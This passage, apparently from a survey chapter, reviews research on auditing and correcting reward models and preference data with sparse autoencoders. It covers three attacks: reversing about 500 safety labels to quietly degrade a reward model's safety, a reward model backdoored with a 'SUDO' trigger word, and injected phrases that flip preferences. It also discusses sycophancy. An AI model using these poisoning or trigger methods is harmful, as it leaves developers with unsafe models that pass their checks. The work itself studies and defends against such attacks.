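Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings of 30 models after relabelling, and 16 of the ratings changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a gain of that size, a model would win about 66% of votes against one it had previously tied with. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

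The models did not change, so these shifts show how much a model's rank depends on how one treats votes about refusals. The adjusted ranking combines Arena users' preferences on most requests with the researchers' judgment on some of the others. That doesn't make it a more accurate measure of what those users like, but a developer choosing a model for the public may well prefer it.

### Adjusting for individual annotators

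Relabelling gives every annotator the same corrected answer. Movva and colleagues tried letting the answer vary by annotator for the choice between lists and prose, which divides Community Alignment's annotators more than any other trait.

They fitted a general regression on the half of the annotators who had made the fewest judgments. For each of the others, they estimated a personal coefficient for prose by starting from the general one and adjusting it only as far as the person's choices in 1 to 16 conversations justified.

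Suppose the general coefficient is −0.37 and people vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.42, as in the earlier estimates. One annotator's conversations, taken alone, suggest +0.5 with a standard error of 0.6. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

$$\hat\beta_a=\frac{-0.37/0.42^2+0.5/0.6^2}{1/0.42^2+1/0.6^2}\approx-0.08$$

The model would then treat this person as nearly indifferent to prose, instead of as someone who dislikes it. More conversations would shrink the standard error and move the estimate closer to +0.5.

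Personalising this one feature with 16 conversations per annotator raised the AUC on each annotator's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. That is a gain of roughly 0.01, since the AUC of the 32 features on this dataset is about 0.69. The gain is small partly because the feature is active in only 16% of pairs. When only a few conversations were available, choosing the ones whose responses differed most in format worked better than choosing at random.

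Movva and colleagues chose to personalise formatting because mistakes there do little harm, whereas personalising political content could put users in an echo chamber. They accept that a black-box method might predict each person's choices better. They changed only a regression that predicts choices, and did not have a model write different answers for different people.

### Finding the pairs that teach safety

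In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's activations to choose which preference pairs to change. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward model's activations, using general text first and then the safety data.

To find the features that concern safety, the researchers measured how much more active each feature was in preferred responses than in rejected ones. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest differences from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that scored 5. They then scored every pair by how much more its preferred response showed the safe features and lacked the unsafe ones, compared with its rejected response. A high score means the pair is a clear example of safety, while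 a low score means the less safe response appears to have been labelled as preferred.

Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the rest, a process they call denoising. They compared this with removing pairs at random and with removing pairs based on the gap between the two responses' reward scores. They evaluated the models on the original RewardBench. These are the safety scores after removing 4% of the data, the share at which the SAE method did best.

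| Which pairs they removed | Safety, 1B model | Safety, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| Random pairs | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| Pairs chosen by reward gap | 92.84 | 94.46 |
| Pairs chosen by SAE features | 94.20 | 96.46 |

Because the scores were already high, the gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points cut the smaller model's errors by about a quarter and the larger model's by nearly a third. However, the 1B result could be partly luck. Removing random pairs gave that model scores from 91.22 to 92.97, depending on the share removed, and the SAE method's 94.20 is its best score across five shares.

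The 3B result is stronger, since every SAE score in the main table is above every random one. But the paper gives two different safety scores for what seems to be the same 3B run with 8% of pairs removed, 95.95 in the main results and 94.83 in a later comparison. For the 1B model, the scores are 93.38 and 92.86. Shi and colleagues don't explain these differences, and the 3B difference equals most of the gain.

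Removing more than 4% did not help further. Shi and colleagues think that doing so also removes rare boundary cases that help a reward model generalise. In some low-scoring pairs, annotators may have rightly preferred a helpful answer to a harmless question that sounded dangerous. Without these pairs, a reward model has fewer examples of when not to refuse.

### Poisoning as a test of the selection

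Shi and colleagues also tried to make safety worse by reversing the labels of the pairs that taught it most clearly. If the features correctly identify those pairs, reversing a few of their labels should damage safety and leave other abilities alone. This table shows the scores after reversing 5% of the labels, with RewardBench's chat questions as the measure of general ability.

| Which labels they reversed | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
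|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| Random pairs | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| Pairs chosen by reward gap | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| Pairs chosen by SAE features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |

Choosing which labels to reverse by reward gap damaged both safety and chat performance, while choosing them by SAE features damaged safety more and did not damage chat. Reversing 0.5% of the labels this way, about 500 pairs, lowered safety to 83.11 in the 1B model and 86.89 in the 3B model, while reversing the same number at random had no measurable effect. This is the best evidence in *SAFER* that the features track what the reward model learns about safety, because the effects are far larger than the noise in the denoising results.

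The experiment also shows that someone able to alter a few hundred labels could make a reward model less safe without affecting its general scores. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method could serve as a blueprint for such attacks. The method could also help a defender, because reversing a pair's label reverses the sign of its score. If an attacker flips a pair that strongly taught safety, the pair moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where denoising would remove it. This defense works only if the defender took the SAE and its safety features from a reward model trained on clean data.

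The method worked well only when the SAE's training data included safety data. When Shi and colleagues used an SAE trained only on general text, removing 4% of the pairs left the 1B model at 90.27, worse than removing none.

The feature descriptions can also mislead readers. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature was more active in the preferred responses, which in this data are mostly the safe ones. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain why a request is offensive. The description's wording does not affect pair selection, because the sign comes from the activations.

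### Auditing a full preference dataset

Bhalla and colleagues studied Dolci, the open data behind the Olmo 3 models, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions using Dolci's example conversations, then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO.

Their audit can start from a kind of prompt, as described earlier, or from a kind of response. In the response version, they sort about 65,000 SAE features into 814 groups that tend to be active together. They also sort the preference pairs into 512 clusters by the features that appear in either response, ignoring which response won. For each cluster, they then check whether a feature group appears more in the winning responses than in the losing ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.

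Sorting the pairs without regard to which response won is important because, if the clusters already separated pairs by winner, a preference found inside a cluster would only reflect how the researchers had made that cluster. Bhalla and colleagues also split the data in half and kept a finding only if it held in the same direction in both halves.

An auditor then looks through the results in an interactive viewer. For example, selecting a group of prompts that ask for taboo or illicit fiction shows a summary written by a language model, sample prompts, and the response features that the labels favour or disfavour most for those prompts. Selecting the feature group about Judaism and Christianity shows in which parts of the data the labels favour religious discussion. The auditor reads the examples and decides whether the model should learn each pattern.

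In Dolci, the response version found pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests. As predicted, the model resisted harmful requests less well on standard safety tests after DPO than before. The prompt version found rarer patterns, including pairs that rewarded questionable fan fiction, agreement with users' speculative physics, and links to web pages on sensitive subjects. Other pairs rewarded recognising which benchmark a question came from, and a model that does this is hard to evaluate fairly.

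### Subtracting a concept from the reward

To suppress one of these patterns, Bhalla and colleagues start from the objective of preference training, a high reward $r$ minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

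where the second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved, and $\beta$ sets how much moving costs. The probabilities have to add up to one, which brings in a constant $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+1\right)-\mu=0$$

Solving for $\pi$, and folding everything that doesn't depend on $y$ into a constant of proportionality, gives the best possible model:

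$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Solving the same equation for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant, which is the score that DPO assigns to a response.

Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, such as helpfulness, bold text and compliance with harmful requests. If $s_u(x,y)$ measures how strongly a response shows an unwanted concept $u$, a developer can train on $r-\lambda s_u$ instead of $r$. The best model becomes

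$$\pi'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda s_u(x,y)/\beta}$$

The last factor cancels the advantage that the concept gave.

Suppose the starting model complies with a dangerous request half the time, the reward is 1 point higher for complying than for refusing, and $\beta=0.5$. After training, the odds of complying are $e^{2}$ to 1, so the model complies 88% of the time. Let $s_u$ be 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With $\lambda=1$, the model complies half the time, as before training. With $\lambda=2$, it complies only 12% of the time. A negative $\lambda$ strengthens a concept in the same way.

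In DPO, the correction goes inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta+\lambda\,\Delta s_u\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, and $\Delta s_u$ is how much more of the concept the chosen response has than the rejected one. When the chosen response has more bold text, for example, the term $\lambda\Delta s_u$ already accounts for part of the choice, so training pushes the model less toward using bold. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping.

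They compare it with other ways to keep the model from learning a concept. Data filtering deletes the pairs, or just the words, that carry the concept. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training, such as a request to use many emojis, and removes it afterwards. The instruction accounts for the emojis in the chosen responses, so the model doesn't have to learn a general habit of using them. Activation steering adds a direction for the concept to the model's activations during training, for much the same reason.

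The derivation assumes the concepts are independent, so subtracting one does not change the others. The experiments show how often real concepts are not independent.

### What changed in the trained models

Bhalla and colleagues first planted traits in the training data. They rewrote about 5% of Dolci's training responses to show a trait such as formality, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, and added preference pairs (about 5% of the set) in which the response with the trait was preferred. The model trained on the goblin data then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a standard set of tests. All four interventions could reduce the planted traits, although deleting words worked less well for traits like overconfidence that have no fixed vocabulary.

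The next experiment targeted a real problem, the heavy formatting that models pick up from DPO. The researchers tried to suppress bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes one at a time, and counted each by searching the model's answers. Word filtering and reward shaping worked best, bringing formatting back towards its level before DPO with little loss of accuracy on general tests.

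But suppressing one kind of formatting usually suppressed the others too. The researchers' overall comparison counts this spillover as success, because it measures how much the untargeted formats decreased. That suits a developer who wants plainer answers overall, but not one who wants fewer emojis and the same number of tables. Interventions based on SAE features spilled over less than those based on simple classifiers, but they also reduced formatting less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains the smaller reduction, since suppressing a feature for bold in Markdown would leave one for bold in LaTeX.

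The safety results cover four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest used the Tulu 3 preference data instead of Dolci. Ordinary DPO made the models refuse fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was an improvement. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping much of the accuracy gained from DPO. Raising $\lambda$ made a model refuse harmful requests more often, so a developer can choose a point on the trade-off.

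Steering had an unwanted indirect effect. When the researchers steered the chosen responses towards refusal during training, the finished models became less responsive to the refusal direction itself. Steering the rejected responses, where the data trained the models not to refuse, worked better.

The rare patterns the prompt version found were much harder to fix. For each one, the best intervention reduced the behaviour on average, but only the drop in invented links on sensitive topics was statistically significant. The researchers deleted preference pairs that matched the fan fiction pattern, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour. They then found many more such stories in the example conversations the model had learned from before DPO.

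Sycophancy was similar. The model already scored high on sycophancy tests before DPO, as Claude 2 had in Sharma and colleagues' study. Reward shaping only brought sycophancy back down to its pre-DPO level, and a very large $\lambda$ lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. An auditor who examines only preference pairs can miss that a habit began earlier in training.

Simple traits were easier to strengthen. As the weight on playfulness in reward shaping grew, a model's answers became steadily more playful, and accuracy fell roughly in step.

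Many of these interventions used tools other than SAE features. The refusal and playfulness experiments used directions calculated from contrasting examples, and text searches identified the fan fiction. This fits Peng and colleagues' view of SAEs as tools for proposing concepts.

### Relabelling, removing and reshaping

A made-up example shows how the three kinds of repair differ. In each of 100 preference pairs about dangerous requests, one response complies and the other refuses. The complying response wins 80 times. As with the lists in the baking example, a model that learns only from the difference between complying and refusing gives complying an advantage of 1.39 points. The table shows how much a developer would have to do under each method to remove or reverse that advantage.

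| Goal | Labels to reverse | Pairs to remove | Size of $\lambda\,\Delta s_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference either way | 30 | 60 | 1.39 |
| Refusing favoured about five to one | 63 | 76 | 3.00 |

Reversing a label narrows the gap in wins between the two sides twice as much as removing a pair, because it takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. Removing pairs can only bring out a preference that some raters already expressed. If complying had won all 100 times, removing pairs could never teach the model to refuse. Bhalla and colleagues make the same point about filtering, which can block a behaviour but can't strengthen its opposite beyond what the data contains.

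Reversing a pair's label also reverses the preference on every other difference between the two responses. If the unsafe response was also better written, the relabelled pair teaches the model to prefer worse writing. Removing a pair loses whatever else the model could have learned from it. Reward shaping keeps every pair and label, but it depends on a score for the concept. If that score measures formatting in general instead of the intended concept, reward shaping will suppress all formatting.

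Movva et al. and Shi et al. kept the side effects of relabelling small by changing a small number of carefully chosen pairs. None of the three groups tested all three methods on the same data, so we can't tell from their results which one a developer should prefer. Relabelling and removal are both easy places to start because neither requires changing the training code.

### Who decides which preference is a fault

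Movva and colleagues describe many of Arena's votes as misaligned, though a company that makes a writing tool for adults might reasonably keep the votes for sexual or grotesque fiction. The rise from 8.9% to 46.2% shows that relabelling brought the reward model closer to the safety standard that RewardBench 2's makers chose, but it can't show that the voters were wrong about what they wanted.

Relabelling a pair also records a choice that nobody made, while removing it assumes only that a model shouldn't learn from it. The difference would matter for Community Alignment's penalty on sustainability advice. Annotators seem to have rejected that advice mostly because it was irrelevant, so reversing their choices would teach a model to give more irrelevant advice. A developer worried about the penalty would do better to collect new pairs in which sustainability is relevant to the request. A developer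 can't tell from the change in win rate whether raters were careless, had good reasons or held values the developer doesn't share, and each case calls for a different response.

*SAFER* used existing safety labels and GPT-4o's ratings to determine what counted as safe. Shi and colleagues also had people rate 500 features, and more than 80% of the human scores matched GPT-4o's exactly. That check covers only whether a feature relates to safety, which is easier to judge than which of two responses should be preferred.

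Users of the viewer that Bhalla and colleagues built make the decision themselves. Some choices are easy, since hardly anyone wants a model to invent links for people seeking help with sensitive problems. Others depend on the product, such as how playful an assistant should be or which fiction it may write. A developer who relabels pairs can publish the list so that others can dispute each one. Reward shaping produces no such list, only a concept score and a value for $\lambda$. An outsider would need both, along with the data, to work out whose choices were overridden in training.

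## Experiments that edit the reward model

Relabelling or removing preference pairs only helps if the developer can retrain the reward model. Several research groups have instead edited a trained reward model, or built one from SAE features so that its score is easier to interpret and adjust. These methods suit someone who has downloaded a reward model without its training data.

### Switching off formatting features

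Sun and colleagues developed SteerRM to remove reward models' preference for Markdown, a bias that targeted tests had already documented. The method doesn't look for new biases.

The researchers first built pairs of answers that differ only in formatting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions about code, mathematics, reasoning and everyday matters, answered each one in Markdown, and then deleted the markup. After dropping near-duplicates and failed conversions, they kept 500 pairs, 125 from each subject.

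They ran both versions of each answer through a reward model and through ready-made SAEs for its early layers, with 131,072 features per layer. For each feature $j$, they subtracted its average activation on the plain answer from its average activation on the Markdown answer. The mean of these differences over the 500 pairs, $\mu_j$, shows how strongly the feature responds to Markdown. Their spread, $\sigma_j$, shows how much the response varies from pair to pair. The researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and combined them into a strength-stability score:

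$$\mathrm{score}_j=\frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j+\epsilon}$$

The bars mark the rescaled values, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a strength of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2 scores about 3. One with a strength of 0.9 and a spread of 0.6 scores about 1.5, so the weaker but steadier feature ranks higher. A feature that barely responds to Markdown can also score highly if its response hardly varies and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

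SteerRM selects the ten features with the highest scores across layers 0 to 9. When the reward model reads a response, SteerRM sets those features to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining features, and passes the result to the next layer. It doesn't edit later layers because the SAEs come from the base Llama model and reconstruct the reward models' activations poorly above layer 9. Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3, which makes sense for features that respond to characters such as asterisks.

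### What the repair gained and lost

Sun and colleagues tested six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B on the RM-Bench benchmark. For each item, the model chooses between a correct response and an incorrect one. The incorrect response has fancier formatting on the Hard split, the correct response has fancier formatting on the Easy split, and both have the same formatting on the Normal split. The table shows accuracy before and after SteerRM.

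| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
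| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard split but fell by 5.1 points on the Easy split and 1.0 on the Normal split, so overall accuracy rose by less than half a point. The drop on the Easy split is not necessarily a fault, because some of the original score came from rewarding formatting that happened to accompany the right answer.

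The gap between the Easy and Hard splits is a better measure of the bias, since a reward model that ignored style would probably score about the same on both. SteerRM reduced the average gap from 42 points to 29 or 30, a drop of roughly 30%. The repaired models still chose the right answer on the Hard split only 53.5% of the time, a little better than guessing.

The result also depends on having enough pairs to find the features. On the Skywork model, 500 pairs gave a gain of 9.2 points on the Hard split and 1,000 pairs gave 6.8, but 100 pairs gave only 1.4. Sun and colleagues describe performance with 100 pairs as comparable to the default, which fits the overall average but not the Hard split.

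Features found on Skywork also worked on the other five models, but the overall average fell in four of them. On Tulu 3, the features raised Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. Developers would therefore do better to look for features in the model they intend to repair. The method also worked on a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, where new features raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8% and left the average almost unchanged.

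Sun and colleagues also tested a politeness bias by having GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect responses in 200 mathematics and coding pairs. Skywork's accuracy dropped from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features brought it back to 66.0%. This recovery is encouraging, but it amounts to ten pairs, too few to say much about the size of the effect.

### Whether SteerRM needs its SAE

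Sun and colleagues tested a simpler method without an SAE. They averaged the difference between the Markdown and plain activations at each layer and subtracted this average from every response's activations. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that removing the bias requires sparse features, because the average difference mixes formatting with content quality.

The Skywork results suggest another explanation. After the subtraction, Skywork's accuracy was 20.8% on the Easy split and 81.5% on the Hard split, so the model had begun to penalise formatting heavily. Each layer passes its activations on to the next, so subtracting the full difference at several layers in a row can remove the same difference more than once. A fairer comparison would subtract a smaller amount, or only the part of each activation that points in the Markdown direction. The experiment shows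 that one crude subtraction fails, but not that the SAE is necessary.

The benchmark comparison also lacks a run that rebuilds the activations with every feature left on. Rebuilding alone changed a model's score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer, so some of the effect on accuracy may come from the SAE's errors.

Some of the ten-feature candidates had misleading automatic descriptions. A feature that responds to Markdown emphasis was described as "references to data structures and functions used in programming", and another, active on headings and code blocks, was described as being about software installation. An auditor looking for such a bias with only the descriptions, and not the paired answers, would probably have passed over both features.

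### Rewording that reverses a choice

A reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this preference instability. They define a reward model as unstable on a pair if it ranks the two responses correctly at first, but reverses the ranking after some edit that preserves both the content and the human ranking.

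They produced such edits in three ways. For paraphrases, they found the words the score was most sensitive to, had GPT-4o replace them with close equivalents, and repeated this until the model's preference flipped. For injected phrases, they added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and added a claim to the worse one that it was helpful and safe. The third edit required a reward model deliberately poisoned during training so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

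Paraphrases are the fairest test of a reward model's instability because they preserve meaning. Adding a warning that a response may be misleading arguably makes it worse, so a lower score isn't entirely unreasonable.

The researchers then tested whether they could detect altered pairs from a model's activations. They trained an SAE on each of four reward models, took the difference between the two responses' feature activations, and gave it to a small classifier. On paraphrased pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, the classifier was right 92% to 95% of the time. With raw activations instead, it was right only 51% to 56% of the time, close to guessing. On the "SUDO" pairs, it was right 93% of the time with SAE features and 54% with raw activations.

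The raw activations must also contain the signal, but the classifier may have missed it partly because of averaging. The researchers average over all the words in a response. The SAE extracts features from each word before that step, so a feature active on one odd word can survive where the raw signal gets diluted. The researchers report that the SAE's advantage held against additional baselines.

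It is less clear what the classifier detected. It learned to separate original text from text that GPT-4o had rewritten, so it may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Adding paraphrases that did not flip the model's choice would test this. Nagilla and colleagues similarly found that features that seemed to track good reasoning mostly tracked whether a solution was finished.

### Two ways to restore the original choice

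Liu, Chen and colleagues tested two corrections. In feature steering, they list the features that become most active on altered text and suppress them whenever the reward model scores a response. In residual correction, they leave the reward model alone and add a second number to its score:

$$R_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=R(x,y)+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{z}(x,y))+b$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector of the response's average feature activations, LayerNorm rescales it, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. Training rewards a correct ranking on altered pairs and penalises any correction on unaltered ones.

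The table gives results on the harmlessness data for the Skywork model and, for the trigger word, the poisoned model. The tests use only pairs that each model got right originally but wrong after the pair was altered. So before any correction, the models score 0% on the altered pairs and 100% on the originals.

| Edit | Method | Altered pairs right | Original pairs still right |
|---|---|---|---|
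| Paraphrase | Steering raw activations | 8.0% | 93.2% |
| | Steering SAE features | 29.5% | 85.8% |
| | Residual correction | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Injected phrase | Steering raw activations | 10.3% | 86.5% |
| | Steering SAE features | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| | Residual correction | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Trigger word | Steering raw activations | 0.8% | 98.1% |
| | Steering SAE features | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| | Residual correction | 21.3% | 97.7% |

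Steering SAE features nearly cancels the trigger word's effect, probably because a single word activates a few features strongly. Residual correction works well against stock phrases. Neither method does much here about paraphrases, which are the most likely of the three to appear in ordinary use. Residual correction recovered more paraphrases on factual questions, between 52% and 82% depending on the model.

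The losses on original pairs matter because most text that a reward model scores is unaltered. Against paraphrases, SAE steering loses 14.2 of every 100 original pairs and recovers 29.5 of every 100 altered ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about a third of all pairs are altered. Against injected phrases, residual correction loses 3.9 and recovers 81.3, so it improves overall accuracy once about 5% of pairs are altered. These figures somewhat overstate the losses because they leave out pairs that the model originally got wrong and that a correction might happen to fix.

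SAE steering can also lower a reward model's overall accuracy. In a second Skywork model, built on Qwen3-4B, steering against paraphrases cut accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, while residual correction left it at 83.0%.

Both corrections require examples of the alteration in advance. The method also highlights the words that most activate the unstable features, which identified the trigger word and the added phrases. This would help someone who already had text containing the trigger, but not someone who didn't know which word to try. The next step is to monitor these features while a language model trains against the reward model, which Liu, Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

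### A reward model with a readable score

Zhang, Shi and colleagues build SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features, instead of repairing an opaque model. They start with a Llama 3 language model and train an SAE on activations from its middle layer, using only the last token of each sentence to get features about whole statements rather than single words. They then remove the upper half of the language model, attach the SAE's encoder in its place, and add one weight per feature. They train those weights and the lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the encoder fixed.

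In the version of SARM built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, each response activates at most 192 of 65,536 features, and the score is the sum of their contributions. This makes it much easier to measure each feature's effect. Riggs and Brinkmann had to estimate which features mattered and then ablate 300 of them to check, whereas in SARM, setting a feature's weight to zero changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution.

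The readable score did not obviously cost accuracy. The figures below are from RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, from the 8B Llama | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 70 billion | 72.2 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | not public | 72.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| SARM, from the 3B Llama | 2.0 billion | 62.5 | 84.9 | 56.0 |

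About two thirds of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from the questions about ties. Zhang, Shi and colleagues don't compare SARM with an ordinary reward model cut off at the same layer and trained in the same way, so the exact loss in performance from making the model readable is unknown. When they replaced the SAE encoder with a random layer of the same size, the overall score fell only to 68.4. A reward model with this structure can evidently do fairly well even if its features don't mean anything.

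Training also changes the layers beneath the frozen encoder, so a feature's meaning may change too. The researchers sensibly wait until after training to have GPT-4o describe the features, but they don't report testing the descriptions on new text, which Movva and colleagues did.

The sum makes a score exact, but an auditor still has to read the passages for each feature because its name can be misleading. The feature named "Ethical considerations" has a weight of $+7.06\times10^{-4}$, among the largest listed, yet one of its three printed passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An auditor would want to know that the model rewards this stock closing line, but couldn't tell from the feature's name. "Derogatory and offensive" has a weight of $-8.28\times10^{-4}$, and its examples include a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar.

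Because the weights are exposed, anyone can also edit them. The researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety and compared the scores before and after. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, and all other scores hardly changed. The researchers do not report whether the model then chose the safer response more often. They did not train a language model against SARM.

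### A reward model from 256 directions

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) aim to build a reward model that takes few resources to train. They run preferred and rejected responses through an existing language model and its SAE, then pick 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. They project each response's activation onto the decoder directions of these 256 features, and a small network with one hidden layer turns the resulting 256 numbers into a score. They train only this network, which has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as ordinary reward models.

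With about 1,000 training pairs per task and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, SparseRM matched or beat most of the ordinary reward models in the comparison. The next table shows how much the choice of directions contributed.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
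| SAE feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The full activation, no SAE | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, and the full activation did at least as well. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the language model's activations, which already separate these responses. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that partly random SAEs pass many tests.

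SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM. Its hidden layer mixes all 256 numbers, so the score doesn't split into contributions from separate features. And because it measures each response along a feature's direction, it gets a number even when the feature is inactive, so the feature's description may not apply to that number.

Liu, Li and colleagues used SparseRM to filter training data for language models, not as the reward. In each of five rounds, the language model wrote two answers to each question, one meant to be correct and one meant to be incorrect. The researchers discarded the pairs in which SparseRM scored the answer meant to be incorrect higher, then trained the model on the rest with DPO. After training, the 9B model assigned a higher probability to the safer response in 78.1% of SafeRLHF test pairs without a filter, 78.7% with an ordinary reward model as the filter,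 and 79.9% with SparseRM. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 62.0% without a filter to 65.2% with SparseRM.

A filter using the full activation scored slightly better as a reward model but scored lower on SafeRLHF after training, at 78.7%. The researchers suggest that the SAE directions generalise better to text unlike the training data. That is possible, but the difference is about 12 pairs in a test set of 1,000. They report the best of the five rounds, which slightly raises every method's score, and they do not measure what the trained models write.

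### Choosing edits for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues argue that earlier work with sparse features doesn't connect readable attributes to edits that a developer can reuse. SARM and SparseRM build new reward models, while most editing methods apply one fixed correction for one named bias. Their method, BiasReducer, prepares a correction for each of several traits and then selects which to apply to a given dataset.

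A reward model's last step is a weighted sum of its final activations, $r=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$, and BiasReducer changes only the weights $\mathbf{w}$. The researchers first train the SAE-like encoder with one unit tied to each trait. They then find $\mathbf{C}_a$, the direction in which the activations tend to move as the unit for trait $a$ becomes more active. The edited weights are

$$\mathbf{w}_a(\lambda)=\mathbf{w}-\lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{C}_a}{\mathbf{C}_a\cdot\mathbf{C}_a}\,\mathbf{C}_a$$

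apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. Suppose there are only two activations, the weights are $(2,1)$, and longer responses move the activations in the direction $(1,2)$. One step in that direction adds $2+2=4$ points. With $\lambda=1$, the weights become $(2,1)-0.8\times(1,2)=(1.2,-0.6)$, and the same step adds $1.2-1.2=0$. With $\lambda=0.5$, it adds 2.

The edit has side effects. If the first activation also rises when an answer is correct, the edit cuts the reward for that rise from 2 points per unit to 1.2. Liu, Miao and colleagues therefore test the edited model on held-out preference pairs and choose, for each trait, the strength that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit.

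BiasReducer chooses edits for a new dataset using the responses and their original scores, without preference labels. It ranks the traits by how closely the score follows each one in that dataset, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. One version applies only the top edit, and another combines several.

The edits cover only the traits on the researchers' list (length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis), so no edit would specifically target the preference for precise confidence percentages that RewardExplainer found.

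These are the average accuracies of five reward models on three tests. The RRM method trains the reward model further to resist such biases.

| Test | Original | RRM | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

Combining several edits worked better than further training on average, although RRM was better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. All three tests concentrate on cases where a bias leads to the wrong choice. SteerRM gained accuracy on the Hard split but lost it on the Easy one. BiasReducer's main results don't include an Easy split, so any loss there is unknown. The accuracy budget limits the loss of accuracy, but only on data similar to the held-out pairs.

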